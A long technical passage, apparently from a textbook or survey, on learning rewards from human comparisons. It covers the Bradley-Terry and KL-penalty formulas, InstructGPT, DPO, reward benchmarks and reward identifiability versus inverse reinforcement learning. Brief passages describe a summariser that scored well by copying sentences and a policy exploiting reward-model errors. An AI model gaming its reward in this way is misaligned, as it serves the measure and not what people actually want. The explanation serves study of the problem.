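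Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, since reading the prompt takes time and a person who has read it once can judge several texts. The choice model is the same with four options, so the probability of choosing each text is proportional to the exponential of its score. They then trained the language model on these scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

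"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one. Collecting 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement.

Summarisation went less well, despite 60,000 comparisons per dataset, because the reward model learned what the human judges preferred, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model was copying whole sentences from the posts. Judges also preferred a baseline that just copied a post's first three sentences, choosing it over the human summaries 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying,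 and they suspect that some judges checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with the judges only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time.

### The KL penalty

A reward model for text can only be accurate on text that resembles its training data. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score, so that the policy $\pi$ earned

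$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the language model before reinforcement learning. If training makes a response ten times as probable as it was before, the policy pays $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with how reliably people choose.

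The policy with the highest expected reward under this formula gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}$. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally probable at first, with scores that differ by 2. The best policy chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it almost always does. A response that the original model almost never writes needs a much higher score to become common.

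The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably, and it stops the policy from producing the same response every time. In the story experiments, people judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A weak penalty gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward model.

### From summaries to chatbots

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summaries of Reddit posts and supervised the judges much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and collected comparisons in large batches so they could check quality before training. The judges now agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

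"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained a reward model on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on that reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of this gain came from longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the trained policies' results by about five points. The researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons rather than from collecting more human data.

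Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models by swapping the roles of the people in a summary. The larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time, so it was not just rewarding fluent prose. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges chose it 76% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by 1.8.

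Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that customers send to a language model. Their InstructGPT followed three steps that became the standard recipe:

1. Fine-tune a language model, here GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts, mostly with responses written by contractors.
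2. Ask contractors to rank several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and train a reward model on the rankings.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with PPO on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.

Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch prevented the overfitting. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models could be unstable in training. The KL penalty applied at every token, while the reward model's score came only at the end of the response.

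Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the largest fine-tuned model from step 1 about 73% of the time, so training on comparisons improved the model much more than training on demonstrations alone. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. Higher accuracy would require either modelling individual people or getting them to agree more.

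### Reward models that write before they score

A model with a scalar head judges a response in a single pass and gives no reasons. Many newer reward models instead write out a judgement, for example by analysing each response in turn before naming the better one. *RRC* (2026) calls these generative reward models and the older kind discriminative.

Some designs combine written evaluations with a scalar reward model. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model defines its own criteria, evaluates each response against them and writes a score from 0 to 10. A scalar reward model then reads the whole evaluation, and the method extracts its hidden state just before each written score.

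According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative reward models also handle unfamiliar data better. Their main disadvantage is the computation they need, since training a policy can require millions of scores. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) presents a model that writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain. For image generators, *Z-Reward* (2026) uses a slow reasoning model to train a fast one that scores directly.

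Other systems divide the judgement into written criteria, called a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is the response's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give 3 points for the correct dose, 2 for a warning about side effects and 1 for plain language. A clear answer with the right dose and no warning would earn 4 out of 6. People can inspect and change such a reward, but someone or something has to choose the weights, which is the difficulty with written rewards that comparisons were meant to avoid.

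For mathematics, a reward model may be trained on labels of right and wrong instead of preferences. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer, from process reward models, which learn from a label on each step of the reasoning.

### Testing a reward model

The easiest way to test a reward model is to count how often it picks the response that the benchmark's creators labelled as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built one of the main benchmarks, *RewardBench 2* (2025). It has 1,865 cases on factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and recognising ties. Most cases have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a small language model acting as a judge scored 80.4% on the original RewardBench but 55.8% on RewardBench 2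 with the tie cases excluded. Other benchmarks test for particular weaknesses. RM-Bench, for example, measures whether a model detects small errors and ignores differences in style, and the largest model in *Reason Only When Needed* scored 79.2% on it.

Benchmark accuracy unevenly predicts how well a reward model will train a policy or select good responses. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies on eight strong reward models whose accuracy on *RewardBench 2* ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one came from the least accurate reward model. The differences between policies are small enough to be noise, but 13 more points of reward model accuracy produced no visible improvement. Malik and colleagues conclude that it also matters how well a reward model suits the policy it will train.

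*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models meant to reflect individual users' preferences. It reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between benchmark results and results after PPO (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks.

The link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its results in use is much stronger for tool calls, which are structured requests that a language model sends to other software. In *ToolRM* (2025), language models wrote 32 answers to each problem and a reward model picked one. Accuracy on the paper's benchmark had an average correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy of the chosen answers. A tool call is usually right or wrong, so the benchmark and the task measure nearly the same thing. Picking one of 32 answers also leaves the policy unchanged, whereas PPO can move it towards responses unlike any in the benchmark.

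## Is reward modelling a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Reward modelling is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if the term refers to a kind of inference, but not if it refers to a kind of data. Both methods assume that a person has an unobservable reward function, adopt a rule for how such a person would choose, and look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. But IRL learns from a demonstrator's actions, while reward modelling learns from a labeller's judgements, and this changes what researchers have to know and compute.

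### The same formula with different options

Suppose the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$. Maximum-entropy IRL gives a demonstration $\tau_D$ the probability

$$P(\tau_D) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau_D)\right)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\right)},$$

where the sum covers every trajectory that the demonstrator could have produced. The Bradley-Terry model gives the choice of $\tau_1$ over $\tau_2$ the probability

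$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau_1)\right)}{\exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau_1)\right) + \exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau_2)\right)}.$$

The only difference is the set of options in the denominator. If a demonstrator could produce only two trajectories, the formulas would be identical.

To fit the weights, we follow the gradient of the log-probability. For a demonstration, this is

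$$f(\tau_D) - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau),$$

and for a comparison, with $P_1$ short for $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, it is

$$f(\tau_1) - \bigl[P_1 f(\tau_1) + (1 - P_1) f(\tau_2)\bigr] = (1 - P_1)\bigl(f(\tau_1) - f(\tau_2)\bigr).$$

Both equal the features of the chosen option minus the average features that the model predicts for the choice.

In the two-state world, an agent that starts in A and makes two moves can follow four trajectories. If only visits to B count, each with weight $\theta$, three observations give the following results.

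| Observation | Probability | Gradient at $\theta = 0$ | Gradient at $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person demonstrates A, B, B | $\sigma(\theta)^2$ | 1 | 0.24 |
| A person prefers A, B, B to A, B, A | $\sigma(\theta)$ | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| A person prefers A, B, B to A, A, A | $\sigma(2\theta)$ | 1 | 0.04 |

The demonstration gives exactly as much evidence about the reward as two judgements that (A, B, B) is better than (A, B, A), because the demonstrator in effect chose B over A twice.

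Some methods use sets of options between these extremes. The judges who trained GPT-2 picked the best of four texts, and the Pittsburgh taxi study compared each driver's route with a limited set of good routes.

We can also treat the labeller as the agent in a one-step task with two possible actions, picking one response or the other. The choice model from Bayesian IRL is the Bradley-Terry model when applied to this task, so reward modelling is IRL applied to the labeller. This assumes that the labeller's reward for picking a response equals the response's quality, which would be false for a labeller who clicks at random to finish sooner.

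### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the formula to almost any kind of human feedback. A person picks an option $c^*$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The probability of the choice is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[r(\tau)]\right)}.$$

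The grounding function is needed because a spoken instruction, for example, has no reward of its own, while the requested behaviour does. To apply the formula, a researcher must specify the options and what each one stands for. The table gives eight of the paper's examples.

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
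| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction in the robot's domain | All trajectories that fit the instruction |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in training |
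| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did or what the person expected |
| State of the room | Every state it could be in | Past human behaviour that would lead to that state |

The row on written rewards describes inverse reward design. The row on the off switch shows what the formula adds when feedback is less obvious. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was probably worse than stopping. A robot could also obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because its denominator includes the other instructions the person could have given.

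As $\beta$ grows, the formula turns into a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option to have at least as high a reward as every other option. For demonstrations, this is the optimality assumption used in the first IRL algorithms.

Every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward function, so a robot can combine all the feedback by multiplying the probabilities. Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that could choose which kind to ask for. Demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning its estimate.

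A formula this general can fit very different behaviour, so what it implies in a given case depends mostly on the choice of options and groundings. Jeon and colleagues don't expect it to cover every kind of feedback, and they had to alter the original method slightly to include the state of the room. They reserve the name IRL for learning from demonstrations. On their account, reward modelling and IRL are two cases of a more general inference, and neither is a form of the other.

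### Error bounds for both methods

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the two methods together. It assumes the reward is linear in $d$ known features and that people choose exactly as the formulas describe. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the estimated weights, measured along the directions the data covers, shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

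Their bound for maximum-entropy IRL, which also assumes deterministic transitions, has the same form but grows in proportion to the number of possible trajectories. In the two-state world, 20 moves allow more than a million trajectories. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that demonstrations are a million times less informative. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the bound. A 20-move demonstration there is worth 20 comparisons between trajectories that differ by one visit to B, so longer demonstrations contain more information even though the bound gets worse.

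Rankings fit into the same framework. A person who ranks nine responses in effect chooses the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. A demonstration provides only the first of these choices, but from all possible trajectories. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs instead of treating it as a series of choices. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the correct reward, but that using whole rankings is more precise when there is a lot of data. In their simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than of four.

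Zhu and colleagues also prove that good estimates of the reward model's weights don't guarantee a good policy. If the data rarely includes a certain response, its estimated reward can be much too high, so a policy that picks the response with the highest estimate may choose it. They construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy's expected loss never falls below a fixed level, however many comparisons people make. Scoring each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data solves this problem, and also gives a guarantee for IRL. They see the penalty for moving away from the original language model as a practical way to get a similar effect.

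### What changes when people judge instead of act

A demonstrator chooses from options that the researcher never sees. Jeon and colleagues point out that this lets the demonstrator search through far more trajectories than anyone could show them, but that the researcher may be wrong about which trajectories were possible.

Suppose the switch in A is jammed, so that a demonstrator can only produce A, A, A. That trajectory then has probability 1 under every reward function, so the demonstration contains no information about the reward. An observer who believes that all four trajectories were possible will still conclude that A is better than B. In a comparison, the researcher knows what the options were. A person who watches recordings of A, B, B and A, A, A can say which is better whether or not the switch works.

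Comparisons also include bad behaviour in the data. In IRL, the researcher's model usually has to supply bad behaviour, as things the demonstrator could have done but didn't. A person who compares two poor attempts directly shows which is worse. This is how T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations, could do better than the best demonstration.

However, a comparison gives no information about features that both options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains a rug and a goal. A person chooses between two paths to the goal, one of which crosses the rug. Choosing the path that avoids the rug shows that the person wants the robot to stay off it, but not that reaching the goal matters. A demonstration of the same path shows both, because the demonstrator could have gone somewhere other than the goal.

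Reward modelling and maximum-entropy IRL use different fitting algorithms because they consider different numbers of options. Training on a comparison takes two evaluations of the reward model, and the rest is ordinary classification. Maximum-entropy IRL requires a sum over every possible trajectory. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses, so the algorithm has to compute the sum through efficient planning or estimate it from samples.

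Lambert says that reward modelling and IRL share a problem statement but have "entirely different" implementations. This is a fair description of the standard algorithms, but it understates how closely the two are related. T-REX trains its reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, yet the title of the paper that introduced it calls the method inverse reinforcement learning. The difference in focus seems more important than the difference in implementation. IRL researchers often want a reward function that explains someone's behaviour or carries over to a new environment, while engineers usually fit a reward model to train a particular language model.

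Reward modelling is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if the term covers any inference of rewards from choices, but not if it requires demonstrations. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing an algorithm. The broader one is more useful for theory, because problems that come from inverting a choice model, such as a wrong assumption about how people choose, affect both reward modelling and IRL from demonstrations.

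### Direct preference optimisation

The usual recipe first fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single round of supervised training can replace both steps. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual objective, the reward minus a KL penalty, where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the fine-tuned language model before reinforcement learning:

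$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. To show that the best policy has the form given earlier, we can define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_r$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

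Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels out of that difference. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is therefore

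$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the usual reward model loss with $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Training adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model or new samples from the policy.

For example, suppose there are two possible responses. The reference policy produces the better one 20% of the time, 88% of judges prefer it, and $\beta = 1$. The rewards then differ by about 2, and the best policy produces the better response 65% of the time. We can recover the reward difference from the two policies, since $\log(0.65/0.20) - \log(0.35/0.80)$ is about 2. If we ignored the reference policy, we would get $\log(0.65/0.35)$, which is only about 0.6, because the best policy's probabilities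 depend on the reference policy's as well as on the rewards.

DPO thus infers a reward from a policy by assuming that the policy is optimal, as IRL does. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, its formula for $\pi_r$ becomes the maximum-entropy formula, with whole responses as the trajectories. However, the policy in IRL is a demonstrator's, which the researcher observes, whereas the policy in DPO is the language model's own, which is trained to fit people's comparisons, the same data that reward modelling uses.

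Recovering a reward from a policy tells us little by itself about what anyone wants. Every language model is the best policy for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, even one that has learned nothing useful. Every linear control law is also optimal for some cost, if the cost can take a suitable form. The implicit reward reflects people's preferences only to the extent that their comparisons shaped the policy.

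Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the true reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, the figures for the same models were 36% and 26%. This is encouraging, but the researchers left open how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

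### Is a separate reward model still worth fitting?

There is a theoretical reason to think that reward modelling is not a form of inverse reinforcement learning. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and the policy's own samples add no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and both methods find the exact optimum. For the version with a reference policy, which shows that the two-stage method is equivalent to DPO, the network must also be able to represent the best policy.

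Their experiments nevertheless favoured a separate reward model. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts with two methods, using the same starting model and human comparisons for each. The first method ran DPO directly on the comparisons. The second fitted a reward model to them, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. GPT-4o judged the second method's summaries to be better. A reward model trained on the same comparisons could even improve a policy that DPO had already trained on them.

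Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Better regularisation:** the two-stage method might keep the policy closer to the reference. But both methods used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- **Easier optimisation:** additional samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second stage barely improved the results.
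- **More varied data:** reward models might make better use of comparisons from many sources. But the second stage still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.
- **Better generalisation:** reward models might be more accurate on unfamiliar text. They were, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

The last result came from comparing three ways to represent a reward. A separate network that scores whole responses predicted held-out comparisons best. A reward built from the policy's token probabilities did worse, and DPO's version, which also includes the reference policy, did worst. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many summaries.

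Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions, they will need fewer comparisons to learn a reward model than to learn a policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. In their example of a maze, a reward for reaching the goal without going through walls is easy to learn from whole routes, but a policy must specify the right direction in every cell.

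This is essentially Ng and Russell's original argument for IRL, that a reward function describes a task more concisely than a policy does. In support, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their experiments covered only summarisation, and the argument wouldn't apply to a task where judging a response is as hard as producing it.

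Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate how much a simpler reward should help. They assume a finite number of prompts and responses, comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and exact optimisation. The reward is linear with $d_R$ weights, and the policy's log-probabilities are linear, up to normalisation, with $d_P$ weights. Both methods lose some true reward because of the KL penalty. With $n$ comparisons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the additional loss is about

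$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ with a reward model,} \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ with DPO.}$$

If the reward and the policy both have 100 weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and DPO does better with more data. If the policy needs 1,000 weights, the losses are not equal until a million comparisons. The exact numbers mean little because the formulas omit constants, but a simple reward still gives the two-stage method an advantage when comparisons are scarce.

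The advantage can reverse if the reward model is too simple. Nika and colleagues show that when no linear reward matches the true one, the two-stage method has an extra error that more comparisons can't remove. Lowering $\beta$ reduces DPO's corresponding error, but it also increases the number of comparisons DPO needs.

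## Can the true reward function ever be recovered from the data?

More data reduces random error, but it can't distinguish between two reward functions that predict exactly the same data. For example, someone who sees only perfect behaviour in the two-state world can never learn how much better B is than A. Almost any reward that fits the data will do for training a policy in the environment that produced the data, but in a changed environment, a reward that fits perfectly can produce the worst possible behaviour. Demonstrations can sometimes determine the true reward up to a constant, but only if they come from several environments or the observer makes an extra assumption about the reward. Comparisons of short clips can in theory determine the reward for everything that can happen in a single environment, provided that people's mistakes follow the assumed formula.

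### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward function without changing the behaviour it produces is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

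"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward $R$ gives a reward $R'$ with the same optimal policies, whatever the potential function $\Phi$ and the transitions. When the agent arrives in a state, it gains that state's potential, discounted by one step. When it leaves one step later, it loses the potential, which is discounted to the same amount. These terms cancel over a whole trajectory, except for the potential of the starting state, so the return changes from $G$ to $G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't choose where it starts, so this subtraction is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policies are optimal.

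Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. The bonus for cycling towards a goal was such a change, because riding away again carried no penalty.

Suppose A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 5, with the usual rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B. The table compares the true and shaped rewards, and the returns from taking each action and then following the best policy.

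| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | True action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, switch | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B, switch | 1 | −4 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

Under both rewards, the better action in each state is worth 0.9 more than the other, so the best policy is still to go to B and stay there. But anyone who read the shaped reward as a description of preferences would think the agent mainly enjoys pressing "switch" in A.

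### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares data sources by which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. The table gives the main results, which assume that the environment and $\beta$ are known.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
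| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only the rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
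| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible transitions, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

An optimal policy narrows down the reward function the least. To construct a reward that fits it, we can pick any value for each state, give each optimal action the reward that produces this value, and give every other action any reward that produces a lower one. This assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action, so any action it never takes must be inferior. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward also fits.

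A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the action values are in each state, though not how high they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this limit by counting unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add to 1, so a policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. The two-state world has four rewards and two independent probabilities. At $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator in A switches 71% of the time under either reward in the first table.

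Cao and colleagues prove that the missing $n$ numbers can be the values of the states. If the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, then for any function $v(s)$ at all, exactly one reward fits the policy and makes $v$ the value function:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v(s')\right].$$

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite problems to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

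The other freedom in the table arises when a reward depends on how an action turns out. If a bet wins half the time, rewards of 10 for winning and 0 for losing lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 5 for both, so demonstrations reveal only the average reward.

Comparisons of short clips can rule out rewards that demonstrations can't. If a judge compares one step of switching in A with one step of staying in B, the judge will prefer staying in B 73% of the time under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, the judge would prefer switching in A 98% of the time, so a few dozen answers would rule it out. To determine the zero point as well, the judge would have to compare a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose return is 0. In practice nobody asks for this comparison, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues had to set the zero point of their reward model themselves.

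Whole trajectories are less informative. If every trajectory starts in A, whose potential is 0, the shaped and true rewards give each trajectory the same return, so no comparison can tell the two rewards apart. For a language model that answers once, the trajectory ends after the response, in a state with a potential of 0. Shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which cancels out of comparisons and doesn't affect which response is best.

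### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the returns. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10. This judge would rank them the same way if the middle one were worth 9. A noisy judge with $\beta = 1$ prefers the middle trajectory to the worst one 73% of the time if the middle one is worth 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is worth 9, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference in return.

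The size of the differences in reward between trajectories matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. A coin toss between the best and the worst trajectory is worth 5 on average, so the agent should prefer it to a middle trajectory worth 1 but not to one worth 9. Noiseless rankings of trajectories can't distinguish these two cases. An error-free judge could distinguish them by comparing gambles as well as trajectories, and Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the reward up to scale and potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential.

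How much noise helps depends heavily on its form. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of random error wouldn't reveal how much better one option is than the other, and that their result requires each pair to be compared many times. Real datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so a reward model has to generalise across similar pairs to estimate how often one option would be preferred to the other.

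### When the ambiguity does no harm

Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues find that demonstrations from any of the three usual kinds of demonstrator (optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy) are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data, and so are noisy comparisons. Noiseless comparisons aren't always enough, as the coin toss shows. These results help explain how learned rewards could train good Atari players even though more than one reward function fit the data.

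The finding assumes unlimited data, a correct choice model and a learning algorithm that finds an optimal policy. In practice the algorithm often stops at a worse policy, and then the way the reward ranks suboptimal policies also matters. Potential shaping preserves this ranking, but other changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policy may not.

### A perfect fit that fails after a change

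Suppose a learner has inferred the shaped reward from demonstrations in the two-state world and stored it as a number for each state and action. Someone then swaps the effects of the two actions in A, so that "switch" keeps the agent in A and "stay" moves it to B. Choosing "switch" in A now yields 4.5 at every step, for a total of 45, the most any policy can earn under the learned reward. The agent therefore remains in A forever and earns a true return of 0, when it could have earned 9. An agent that starts in B also moves to A, because the 45 it expects there outweighs the −4 for leaving.

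This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, which concerns bonuses that depend on the state the agent reaches. If the learner had stored 4.5 as the reward for *moving from A to B*, the bonus would have applied to the other button once that button made the move, and the agent would have gone to B. But during training "switch" in A always led to B, so the learner couldn't tell from the demonstrations whether the reward belonged to the action or to the move. Any potential for B relative to A fits the demonstrations equally well. After the swap, the agent behaves correctly only if that potential is between about −1.1 and 0.9.

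Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 gives a more general and more pessimistic result for rewards that may depend on the next state. It applies to all state-action pairs whose outcome probabilities differ between the training environment and the new one. Whatever average rewards we choose for these pairs in the new environment, some reward function produces exactly those averages and still fits the training data perfectly. In the example, pressing "switch" in A never left the agent in A during training, so the reward for that transition could be a million or minus a million.

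The change can also be tiny. Suppose an action used to lead to B 90% of the time and to A otherwise, and now leads to B 89% of the time. Rewards of −50 for arriving in B and 450 for arriving in A average 0 under the old probabilities but 5 under the new ones. Few learning algorithms would choose such extreme numbers, so the example shows the limits of what the data can guarantee, not what usually happens. Skalse and colleagues add that the result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If rewards can't depend on the next state, this freedom disappears, but potential shaping is still possible and is enough to trap the agent in A.

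The theorem covers any data that one could compute from the action values, including all demonstrations. It applies only partly to clip comparisons, because judges see how each action turned out. But these comparisons still provide no information about outcomes that become possible only in the new environment.

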